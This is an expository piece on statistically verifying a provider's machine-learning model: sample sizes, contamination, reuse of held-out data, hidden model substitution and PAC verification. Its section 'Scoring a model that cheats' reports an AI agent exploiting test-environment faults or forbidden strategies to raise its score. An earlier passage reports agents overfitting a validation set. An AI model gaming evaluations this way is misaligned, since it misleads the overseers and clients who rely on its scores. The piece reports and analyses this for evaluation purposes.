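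By Hoeffding's inequality, the lender needs 2,050 records from the self-employed group to know the error on that group to within 3 points. A random sample would need about 205,000 applications to include that many. The client can do much better with stratified sampling, which takes a set number of examples from each group. The lender's 20,000 records include about 200 people from the group, and it could put 100 of them in the held-out set and give the provider the rest. Eight errors in 100 would leave an interval from 3.5% to 15.2%, which is still wide but much narrower than before. The remaining 1,900 held-out records keep the overall estimate almost as precise as it was. To narrow the interval further, the lender has to find more such borrowers, because holding out more of the 200 would leave fewer for training.

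A stratified sample over-represents the small group, so the client must weight each group's error rate by its real share. If the model is wrong on 30% of the small group and 7.8% of everyone else, the true error is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 7.8% = 8.0%. Counting errors across the stratified sample without weighting would give 8.9%. Testing many groups also raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true value. To be 95% confident that the intervals for 20 groups are all correct, the lender can set each interval at 99.75% confidence, which raises the number of records Hoeffding's bound requires per group from 2,050 to about 3,700.

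Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but lending to someone who defaults usually costs the lender more than refusing someone who would have repaid. Suppose the first mistake costs 5,000 euros and the second 500. On the 2,000 held-out records, a model that misses 120 defaulters and refuses 40 good borrowers costs 620,000 euros, while one that misses 40 and refuses 120 costs 260,000, though both are 92% accurate. The lender can instead set its threshold on average cost, which is 310 euros per application for the first model and 130 for the second. Hoeffding's inequality still applies if costs have a maximum, and the margin scales with that maximum. With a maximum of 5,000 euros, the margin is about 150 euros per application. The lender could also limit the share of defaulters the model misses, but only 400 of its held-out records are defaults, so Hoeffding's margin for that rate is nearly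 7 percentage points.

Some cases are too rare for any of this to help. If one applicant in 10,000 is a bankrupt farmer, there is an 82% chance that the 2,000 records contain none, so behavioural test cases are the better check.

### The conditions behind the numbers

All of these formulas require independent examples. Suppose the 2,000 records belong to 500 borrowers with four loans each, and the model is either right about all of a borrower's loans or wrong about all of them. The lender then has only 500 independent observations, and Hoeffding's margin doubles to about 6 points. Sampling one loan per borrower removes this dependence. Shared economic conditions are harder to deal with, because if all the loans date from the same two years, any factory closure or interest-rate rise in those years affected many borrowers together, and more records from the same period would not help.

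The formulas also require that nobody used the held-out examples to build or choose the model. Repeated testing on the same examples gradually breaks this condition and needs a separate analysis.

Clients most easily violate the condition that the examples come from the setting where the model will be used. Suppose 10% of a lender's future applicants resemble people it used to turn away, whose outcomes it never saw. If the model's error on the other applicants is 8%, its overall error could be anywhere from 7.2% to 17.2%, depending on how often it is wrong about that 10%. Credit analysts try to infer the missing outcomes, which is called reject inference. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) cites a self-learning method from 2020 that aims to reduce this selection bias. But inferred outcomes are guesses, and a test that relies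 on them inherits their errors. The lender could get real outcomes by granting loans to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, although more of them will default.

### Collecting the test set again

A client may get a different score on a second test set even if it carefully repeats its sampling procedure. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. They drew images from the original sources and reused the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they also chose images from a similar period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

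The drop is too large to be chance, because 10,000 new images give an exact 95% interval of at most ±1 point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. If the drop had come from developers tuning their models to the old test images over the years, the newest models should have lost the most. But models with higher old scores lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed.

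They had tried to prevent such a difference by matching the two sets on selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that an image shows its labelled class. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that this matching was flawed because the measured share is noisy with only about ten annotators per image. The pool of new candidates contained many unclear images, and some of them got high scores by luck and entered the new set. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 annotators, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

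Later researchers also blame the labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) tested 315 models and counted an answer as correct if it named any object validly labelled in the image. The drop shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11, and for 78 models it was below 1 point. The researchers attribute this to the new set having more images with several valid labels, about 48% against 16% in the old set. But those shares come from separate relabelling projects, and an earlier study of 1,000 images from each set put them at 34.4% and 30.0%, so part of the difference may be due to how thoroughly each project labelled its images.

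Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original ImageNet test labels are wrong, and estimated that the new set has at least 436 wrong labels among its 10,000 images. Their estimate assumes that models behave the same way on both sets. If the new images are harder, the models may make more of the same real mistakes on them, and the estimate would be too high.

The ordinary score still drops in *Fast and Useful* (2026), where a standard classifier trained on 100 of the classes scores 77.1% on its own validation images and 66.1% on the new set. Whatever the exact causes, the ±1 interval covered only random sampling error, and small choices in assembling the test set moved the score by ten times as much. The models' rankings changed far less than their scores. For the lender, the comparison with its in-house model, 92% against 86% on the same records, is therefore a safer basis for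 a decision than the 92% alone.

### When the setting drifts

A model that passed a sound test can fail later because the applicants change. The model that missed 120 of the 400 defaulters and refused 40 of the 1,600 good borrowers had error rates of 30% and 2.5%. If a recession raises the share of defaulters from 20% to 30% and both rates stay the same, the overall error becomes 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2.5% = 10.75%, and the model no longer meets the 90% threshold. Statisticians call this label shift. In covariate shift, the mix of applications changes, for instance because the lender opens branches in another region. In concept shift, applicants with identical forms become more or less likely to default.

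Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested ways for a lender to respond to shifting data, using 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and evaluated it on each later year's loans. They compared leaving the model unchanged with recalibrating it every year, which corrects the predicted probabilities but keeps the ranking of borrowers, and with retraining it every year on the previous three years of loans. They also tried a selective policy that intervened only when the data had shifted far enough and chose the intervention partly by how well the model was still performing. The selective policy performed more steadily than yearly retraining and cost about 73% less, but the model ranked borrowers by risk modestly less well. The saving assumes that retraining costs five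 times as much as recalibration. They also chose the policy's thresholds using the same years on which they evaluated it, so a lender choosing thresholds in advance should expect smaller gains.

From the first day, a lender can compare the distribution of incoming applications with its old records, but this comparison cannot detect concept shift, which changes the outcomes and may leave the applications unchanged. To measure the model's error, the lender has to wait for outcomes, and on a three-year loan it may take three years to learn that a borrower repaid in full.

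## What happens to the test when the provider knows it or can retry it?

The margins calculated so far hold only if the provider knew nothing about the held-out records when it finalized its model. If the lender's 2,000 records leak, the provider could submit a model that stores them and answers "repaid" for everyone else. That model would score 100% on the acceptance test and miss every future defaulter.

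Even a partial leak can change the lender's decision. If a model is correct for 88% of applicants and has stored the answers to a share *s* of the held-out records, its expected score is s + 0.88(1 − s). That score reaches the lender's 90% threshold when the model has stored one sixth of the answers, which is about 333 records.

Contamination, the presence of test examples in training data, can happen by accident. A borrower who appears twice in the lender's files may end up in both the training data and the held-out set. A base model's original training data may have included a public test set. When a client tests a model on the provider's machines, the provider may store the held-out inputs and later train on them. The client sends those inputs without outcomes, but for many tasks the provider's staff or a stronger model could supply the answers.

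### Committing to the model before the test

The client can rule out this kind of tailoring with a commitment, provided that events happen in this order:

1. The provider finishes training and commits to the model by sending its hash.
2. The client then draws or reveals the test examples.
3. The client checks the model against the hash and runs it on the examples.

A model fixed before the examples existed cannot depend on them, so the calculations for a single test apply. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) also assumes, in its theory of auditing, that the data are collected after training and that nobody modifies the model during the audit.

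The lender collected its records long before training, so its test depends on having kept them secret. It could instead test on loans that were still running when the provider committed to its model. The outcomes of those loans could not have leaked before then, but the lender would have to wait for them.

Each commitment covers only one model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends the method to a series of updates by collecting a fresh sample after each candidate is frozen and dividing the permitted probability of error among the candidates. Fresh samples are expensive, so clients are tempted to reuse the old sample to test the next model.

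### Choosing the best of many attempts

Suppose the records stay secret, but the provider may try again after a rejection. A model with a true error of 11% has an 8% chance of passing the lender's test. If the provider submits 20 such models and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%.

The same selection inflates the best score. Let Xᵢ be the amount by which model *i*'s measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy. For any positive λ, exp(λ · max Xᵢ) is at most the sum of the *k* terms exp(λXᵢ), and by Hoeffding's argument each term has an expected value of at most exp(λ²/(8n)). Taking logarithms gives

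E[max Xᵢ] ≤ ln(k)/λ + λ/(8n),

and the best choice of λ turns the right-hand side into √(ln(k)/(2n)). With 1,000 equally good models and 1,000 examples, the winner's score can therefore be too high by up to 5.9 points on average. For 1,000 models on the lender's 2,000 records, the limit is 4.2 points.

The actual inflation is usually smaller. Chance moves the score of a 90% accurate model less than that of a coin-flipper, so the best of 1,000 such models, if their mistakes were independent, would score about 2.2 points too high on the lender's records. Models trained on the same data also tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the inflation further.

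If the provider fixed all the models before seeing any score, the client can correct for the number of attempts. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard bound: the probability that any of the *k* measured errors is off by more than ε is at most 2k · exp(−2ε²n). The lender's 95% margin grows only from 3.0 points for one model to 4.1 for 20 and 5.1 for 1,000. To make this correction, the client has to know how many models were run on its held-out records. Models that the provider tried only on its own data don't count.

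### Learning from the scores

If the provider sees each score before it builds the next model, the models are no longer fixed in advance and this correction fails. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the test set.

If a participant submits 400 lists of random answers to a test of 2,000 yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely, the best list will score about 53%. A majority vote among the lists that score above 50% will score about 60%, because each of those lists agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance and the vote combines their small advantages. The participant still knows nothing about new questions. Blum and Hardt proved that, with *k* lists and *n* questions, this procedure inflates the score in proportion to √(k/n), which grows far faster with *k* than the inflation from picking the best list.

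An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on records with 10,000 attributes each and random labels, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new records. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that correlated best with the label in the training data, keeping only those whose correlation also appeared in the held-out set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on that set. The analyst had tested only one finished classifier, but had already used the held-out records to choose its attributes.

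Protecting against the worst case takes a lot of data. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that if the client reports measured averages as they are, it needs examples in proportion to the number of adaptive queries, which is no better than using a fresh set for each query. Adding carefully chosen noise to the answers reduces the number needed. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) says that for k adaptive queries, the best methods need a number of examples that grows roughly with √k, and that this is essentially the minimum. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 therefore takes ten times the data, compared with about twice as much for queries fixed in advance. The same paper says that a certificate can make a finished analysis easier to check. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes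 a method that handles nearly exponentially many queries, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst has full access to the training data and asks for averages, such as a model's error rate. The algorithm has a tolerance T, for example 0.04, and a budget B. For each query it does the following:

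1. It computes the average on the training data and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus a little random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two were close.
3. Otherwise the query has overfitted the training data. The algorithm returns the held-out average with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

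The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means replacing any one held-out record barely changes the probabilities of its answers, so models built from those answers can't depend much on individual records. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported the classifier's accuracy to within the 0.04 tolerance. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

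The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, all answers to *m* queries are within τ of the truth as long as fewer than B of them overfit. The number of held-out examples required is of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The required size of the holdout set grows only with the logarithm of the total number of queries, so the analyst can ask a huge number of them if few overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that a set of n examples can withstand only about n² hypotheses that overfit.

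The theorem's constants make it impractical for a client like the lender. For 100 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 3 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires more than 150 million held-out records. Using a separate held-out set for each query would take about 460,000 records in total. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiments used settings weaker than the proof requires. The formula is therefore better read as showing how the requirement grows.

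### The Ladder and pass-or-fail answers

Blum and Hardt took a different approach for machine-learning competitions, where a leaderboard ranks the entrants. Their algorithm, the Ladder, tracks only the best result so far:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, for example one percentage point.
2. An entrant submits a model, and the algorithm measures its error on the held-out set.
3. If the error is lower than the best so far by more than η, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η, as the new best.
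4. Otherwise it repeats the old best, and the entrant learns only that the model was not a clear improvement.

The error can improve by η at most about 1/η times, so few different sequences of answers are possible. For each sequence, the entrant's next model is fixed in advance, so the ordinary correction for testing many models applies. Blum and Hardt proved that the published best differs from the true best by at most the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), and that no method can do better than the order of √(ln(k)/n). Dwork and colleagues have a simpler result that covers many such schemes. They show that if the answers so far fit into *b* bits, adaptivity multiplies the probability of a misleading result by at most 2ᵇ.

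For 2,000 records and 100 submissions, the Ladder's proven bound still allows errors above 20 points, too much to be useful. The Ladder did much better in experiments, where Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its step size by testing whether each improvement is statistically significant. When they attacked a leaderboard of 4,000 random labels with a version of the majority vote, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased and the Ladder only slightly. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest run by the competition company Kaggle, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original.

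More simply, the lender can tell the provider only "accepted" or "rejected" and stop at the first acceptance. Before each new attempt, the provider has then learned only that its earlier models were rejected. Its next model would be the same whichever records the lender held, so the 20 attempts count as 20 models fixed in advance. To keep the overall chance of accepting an 11% model at or below 10%, the lender allows each attempt a 0.5% chance, which lowers the permitted number of errors from 200 to about 184. Under this stricter limit, a good model with a true error of 9% passes a given attempt about 64% of the time, down from 94%.

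The margin of error grows if the provider needs more guidance. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) analyses a version of the Ladder that reveals only whether each model beat the previous best. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the 95% margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With the lender's 2,000 records, the same formula gives 3.8 and 7.4 points. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) showed that short answers also protect the data if the client computes each one on a small random subsample, without adding any other noise.

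The Ladder is weaker when a participant enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the data it needs grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Publishing several measures also weakens it, because each way of weighting them gives a new ranking, and a model can come first in one without improving on the others. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that once the number of measures reaches the order of ln(k), the test set must again grow with √k. The lender would therefore lose much of the protection of a single pass-or-fail answer if it gave the provider the model's error rate for each of 20 groups of applicants.

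### How much harm reuse does in practice

Results in ordinary research have been much better than the worst case. When researchers collected a new test set for ImageNet, models scored lower but ranked almost the same. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a similar result from Roelofs and colleagues, who found that Kaggle's public leaderboards predicted the ranking on private data remarkably well, despite thousands of participating teams. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that in this study of about a hundred competitions, the new test data came from the same distribution as the old, so differences in data collection could not distort the comparison.

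The evidence from automated searches over training settings is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for cases in which further search improved the validation score but produced a model that did worse on new data. It found none in about 60% of the runs.

Bertran and colleagues tested one explanation for the good results, that successful training methods can be described briefly. They had AI agents develop models while repeatedly consulting a validation set, then compressed each agent's method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent received only the prompt and the training data. On eight datasets, the 32-token prompts largely reproduced the original performance. Such short prompts can contain little information about individual validation examples, so the original performance cannot have depended much on that information.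 Agents that saw only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

The same agents overfitted when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. The gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short prompts. A client that can afford a second training run could therefore ask the provider for a short written recipe, have someone else follow it, and compare the scores. In the study, this check flagged every checkpoint that exploited the validation set and 9% of those that did not.

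A paid provider may behave more like the second group of agents than the first. Kaggle's final ranking uses data that played no part in the public leaderboard, so overfitting doesn't help entrants win. A provider paid for passing one threshold has no such deterrent. Allouah and Duchi also doubt that the good experience with tests that report one score carries over to tests that report many. They attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks and compared the best published score with the score on held-back data. At the 90th percentile, averaged over the benchmarks, the two differed by 8.4 points when the attack used feedback on individual tasks and by 4.1 points when it used only the overall score. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

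The lender can copy Kaggle's arrangement by using 1,000 records for feedback and the other 1,000 only once, for the final decision. The final margin widens from 3.0 to 4.3 points, but it remains valid however many times the provider used the feedback records.

### Submitting only the winner

A provider can also retry without the audience knowing. On the Chatbot Arena website, users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of preferred providers test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they liked best. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point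 lead wins about 64% of its comparisons. The researchers also entered several private variants on the real site and found that doing so gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

Some of this gain may be legitimate, because trying ten variants and releasing the best is ordinary product development, and the winning variant may really be better. The rest comes from luck in the votes used for the selection, so it would disappear if the site discarded those votes and rated the released model on new ones. Testing identical models isolates the luck, since any difference in their scores must come from it.

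*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena. More votes wouldn't correct this, because the models are fitted to the taste of the users who vote. A client's own data has a different distribution, so the client should give public rankings less weight than a test on its own records.

### Scoring a model that cheats

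With models that act on their own, as programming agents do, the model itself may break the rules during the test. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

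| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures penalises a model that could have solved the task honestly. All three figures also depend on detecting cheating, because an undetected attempt looks like a success. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

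A client should write the scoring rule into the contract before the test. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 15. Its score is 70% if the cheated tasks count as failures, 82% if they are excluded and 85% if they count as passes. With a threshold of 80%, the agent fails under the first rule and passes under the other two.

METR's post also shows how much an outside evaluator can depend on the provider. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

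### Is the tested model the one in service?

A client that receives the parameters can check them against the hash and run the model itself, but one that can only send inputs to the provider's interface doesn't know what produces the answers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information* that a provider may save money by running a smaller model, or may bypass the model and return random answers.

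The simplest statistical test is for the lender to store the answers from the acceptance test, resubmit some of the same applications later, and compare the new answers with the old ones. Two models that are both 92% accurate might disagree on 6% of applications, in which case 50 repeats would expose a substitute with probability 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or 95%. Comparing accuracy takes far more data. To detect a fall from 92% to 90% nine times in ten, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the lender would need about 4,300 records with known outcomes from before the change and as many from after it.

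The provider can recognise repeated inputs and send them to the accepted model. New inputs avoid this, but the client has no stored answers to compare with. A provider can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for one request in ten, the share of changed answers falls from 6% to 0.6%, and the lender needs about 500 repeats for the same chance of detection.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the accepted model may answer the same question differently each time. The client therefore has to compare how often each answer appears. If the accepted model says "yes" to some question 60% of the time and the substitute 50%, a test with the same error rates needs about 500 repetitions before the switch and 500 after. A significant difference doesn't prove fraud, since the provider may have changed its software or its hidden instructions to the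 model.

Zhu and colleagues propose an audit that doesn't need correct answers. A third-party auditor first benchmarks the model during training, recording its accuracy and the mutual information between its inputs and its internal layers, which measures how much the layers reveal about the inputs. Later the auditor inspects the internal outputs behind the answers a client received, estimates the accuracy from them, and checks that successive layers are consistent with each other. The provider must cooperate, and both sides must trust the auditor. The accuracy estimate also relies on a statistical relationship measured on earlier data, which may not hold for new kinds of applicants.

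Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust an auditor, but the provider has to produce a separate proof for each answer. Zhu and colleagues cite a system that takes 88.3 seconds to prove one answer from VGG16, an image classifier that is small by current standards. Proofs for 2,000 answers would take 49 hours. The lender could shorten this by demanding proofs for a random sample of answers it has already received. The provider can't tell in advance which answers it will have to prove, so it gains nothing by recognising test inputs. A demand would expose a substitute model whenever its answer differed from the one the committed model would have given. If 6% of the answers differed, 50 demands would expose the substitute with 95% probability, and the proofs would take about 74 minutes.

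## How can a client tell whether a better model was possible?

The lender's model is wrong on about 8% of applicants, but the held-out set can't show whether a competent provider could have reached 4%. That depends on err(H), the lowest true error in the hypothesis class H, and nobody has trained most of the models in the class.

The client can show that a better model was possible by finding one. If a second provider delivers a model with 5% error on comparable records, the first provider could have done better. If the second model also has 8% error, the lender has learned little, because both providers may have done mediocre work. To show that no model is much better, the client needs evidence about the whole class of models. Goldwasser and colleagues asked when an untrusted provider can supply that evidence, and whether checking it takes fewer examples than training a model from scratch.

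### When a near-perfect model exists

The question is easy to answer if the client knows that some model in the class makes almost no mistakes, as might be true of reading printed account numbers. The client then needs only the ordinary acceptance test, with the permitted error set slightly below a tolerance ε. No model has an error below zero, so a model with a true error of at most ε is within ε of the best. The client needs the assumption only so that an honest provider can pass, and it is enough for this that the best model's error is at most ε/2.

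The number of examples required for this test doesn't depend on the class. The number required to learn a good model grows without limit as the class gets richer, so here learning can take arbitrarily many times more examples than checking.

The lender can't show in this way that its default-prediction model is within 1 percentage point of the best, because the model would need less than 1% error and default is too unpredictable for that. The rest of the theory deals with the agnostic setting, in which learning theorists assume nothing about err(H).

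### Measuring how rich a class is

The usual measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, *d*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them, it contains a model that produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

For example, a lender might predict "repaid" if the credit score is at least *t*, with a different rule for each cut-off *t*. These rules can give a single applicant either label, but no rule predicts "repaid" for the lower-scoring of two applicants and "defaulted" for the higher-scoring one, so the VC dimension is 1. If the lender sets a separate cut-off at each of 50 branches, the rules can produce any combination of labels for 50 applicants, one from each branch, and the VC dimension is 50.

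A class that can reproduce any labelling of many points can also fit noise, so it takes more data to learn. In the agnostic setting, the number of examples needed is of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With that many examples, the measured error of every model in the class is close to its true error at the same time. The client could then estimate err(H) by searching for the model with the lowest measured error, but it would have done the provider's job.

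### What PAC verification requires

Goldwasser and colleagues call their proposal PAC verification. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", after a model of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the basic version, the client and the provider each draw random examples from the data distribution D and exchange messages. At the end, the client either rejects or outputs a model. The protocol must meet two conditions for every D, every ε and every δ:

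- Completeness: if the provider is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the client outputs a model with err(h) ≤ err(H) + ε.
- Soundness: whatever the provider does, and however much computing power it has, the client outputs a model with err(h) > err(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

The client and the honest provider must also be efficient, meaning that their running time and number of examples grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The protocol is useful if the client needs fewer examples than it would need to learn a model itself, or examples that are easier to get. Some protocols guarantee only that the error is at most 2·err(H) + ε.

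The conditions concern only the result, so the client should reject a poor model even if the provider ran its training program without a mistake.

### A certificate for a single cut-off

A client can sometimes use the dataset to calculate a minimum error for every model. If two applicants filled in identical forms and only one of them repaid, any model gives both the same prediction and gets one wrong. The lender could reduce each of its 20,000 applications to ten yes-or-no answers, group the identical ones and count the less common outcome in each group. If those counts add up to 1,300, every model that uses only the ten answers is wrong on at least 6.5% of the records, so one with 8% error could improve by at most 1.5 percentage points. With full application forms, hardly any two records match, so the calculated minimum would be close to zero.

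In a restricted class, the client can also use applicants who are not identical. The simplest example in the paper is the class of cut-offs on a single number. Alongside its model, the provider sends a certificate of loss, which consists of two scores *a* and *b*, with *a* no higher than *b*, and a share ℓ. The provider claims that two groups each make up a share ℓ of all applicants:

- Group A scores below *a* and repays.
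- Group B scores *b* or higher and defaults.

If the cut-off *t* is at or above *a*, the rule predicts "defaulted" for everyone who scores below *a*, so it is wrong about all of group A. If *t* is below *a*, the rule predicts "repaid" for everyone who scores *a* or more, so it is wrong about all of group B. Every cut-off therefore has an error of at least ℓ.

To check the certificate, the client measures the share of its own examples that falls into each group and accepts if both shares are close to ℓ. It also measures the error of the provider's model and rejects if the error is much more than 2ℓ.

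Suppose a cut-off of 50 wrongly refuses 6% of all applicants and wrongly accepts another 6%, for a total error of 12%. The provider sends a = b = 50 and ℓ = 6%, and the lender should find about 120 of its 2,000 records in each group. A careless provider might deliver a cut-off of 70 with an error of 20%. That provider would need a certificate with ℓ = 10%, but none exists, because group A exceeds 6% only if *a* is above 50. Then *b* is also above 50, so group B is at most 6%.

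The certificate determines the lowest possible error only to within a factor of two, because a rule can make both kinds of mistake and the certificate proves only that it must make at least one. The lender learns that the best cut-off has an error between about 6% and 12%, so the provider's 12% could be the lowest possible or noticeably higher than it needs to be.

A suitable certificate always exists if scores vary continuously. As a single score c = a = b rises from the bottom of the scale to the top, group A starts empty and grows, while group B shrinks until it is empty, so at some score the two groups are equal in size. At that score, ℓ is half the error of the cut-off c, so ℓ is at least half of err(H).

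For a single cut-off the protocol saves nothing, because checking the certificate takes about as many examples as learning the cut-off.

### Checking many cut-offs together

This method reduces the number of examples the client needs when there are many cut-offs, such as one for each of *d* branches. The provider sends a certificate for each branch, with that branch's two scores and share. If the client estimated every share separately, the number of examples it needs would grow in proportion to *d*. Instead, it sorts its examples into 2*d* + 1 categories: groups A and B for each branch, and one category for everyone else. The certificates together give the probability of each category. The client then only has to test whether its examples look like draws from that distribution.

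The number of examples such a test needs grows roughly with √d, because the test can use coincidences, which are pairs of examples that fall into the same category. With *n* examples there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so coincidences start to appear once *n* is around the square root of the number of categories. If the real probabilities differ from the stated ones, the pattern of coincidences changes, and the client can notice this with far fewer examples than it would need to estimate any single category's probability well.

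Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the provider's help, the client would need on the order of d/log(d) examples to estimate err(H) or to learn a model with the same factor-of-two guarantee.

This protocol is still far from practical. The client's number of examples also grows with 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε² for learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a tolerance of 10 points requires a million times √d examples for checking and a hundred times *d* for learning, so checking needs fewer examples only when *d* exceeds 100 million. According to the paper, a better test would probably bring the exponent down to 2. An honest provider also needs many more examples than learning requires, on the order of d³, because its certificates have to be very precise.

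*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) improves on this for a related class of models, which predict "repaid" if a number, such as income, falls into any of *d* chosen ranges. Instead of a certificate, the provider sends a summary of the data, which divides the number line into about d/ε pieces of equal probability and reports how the labels are distributed across them. The client tests the summary against its own examples, and a correct summary is enough to find a near-best set of ranges. This removes the factor of two, and the client needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples. For a tolerance of 10 points, again ignoring constants and logarithms, checking takes fewer examples than learning once d exceeds about 10.

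### How much a proof can save

Mutreja and Shafer also proved that no protocol can do much better than this. For every class of VC dimension *d*, a client that checks with random labelled examples needs at least on the order of √d/ε² of them. If learning takes a million examples because *d* is large, checking might take a thousand but not twenty.

The proof compares two situations, both with *d* equally likely inputs that the class shatters. In the first, every label is a fresh coin flip, so every model has 50% error. In the second, each input has a hidden preferred label that comes up 55% of the time, and the class contains a model with 45% error that gives every input its preferred label. A dishonest provider in the second situation can behave exactly as an honest one would in the first and deliver a model with 50% error.

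The client can detect this only by drawing the same input more than once and noticing that its labels agree more often than coin flips would. Two labels of the same input agree 50% of the time in the coin-flip situation and 50.5% in the other. In general the difference is 2ε², where ε is the size of the preference, and detecting it takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ repeated pairs. A sample of *n* examples contains about n²/(2d) such pairs, so the client needs on the order of √d/ε² examples.

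For some classes of models, a proof barely reduces the number of examples the client needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class over about d² inputs, in which each model answers 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half. If the correct answer is always 1, the best model is the one whose 0 answers fall on the rarest inputs. To confirm that a model is close to the best, the client must find out which inputs are rare, which takes as many examples as learning does, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound holds whatever data the provider has, as long as the accepted model must belong to the class.

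The VC dimension alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a model is to check. Somebody has to design a protocol for each hypothesis class, and for some classes no good protocol exists.

### Getting labels from the provider

A client can avoid the √d bound if its task allows stronger assumptions. In query delegation, the client asks the provider for labels and trains the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that each input has one fixed correct label, that the provider can find the label of any input, and that the client can easily get unlabelled inputs.

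Loan outcomes don't fit these assumptions, but suppose the lender also wants a model that recognises complaints among its customers' letters. The protocol would run as follows:

1. The lender picks 20,000 letters at random. Its own staff label 150 of them, also picked at random.
2. It sends all 20,000 to the provider without labels and in mixed order.
3. The provider returns a label for every letter.
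4. The lender compares the provider's answers on the 150 letters with its own. If any differ, it rejects.
5. Otherwise it trains a model on the provider's labels.

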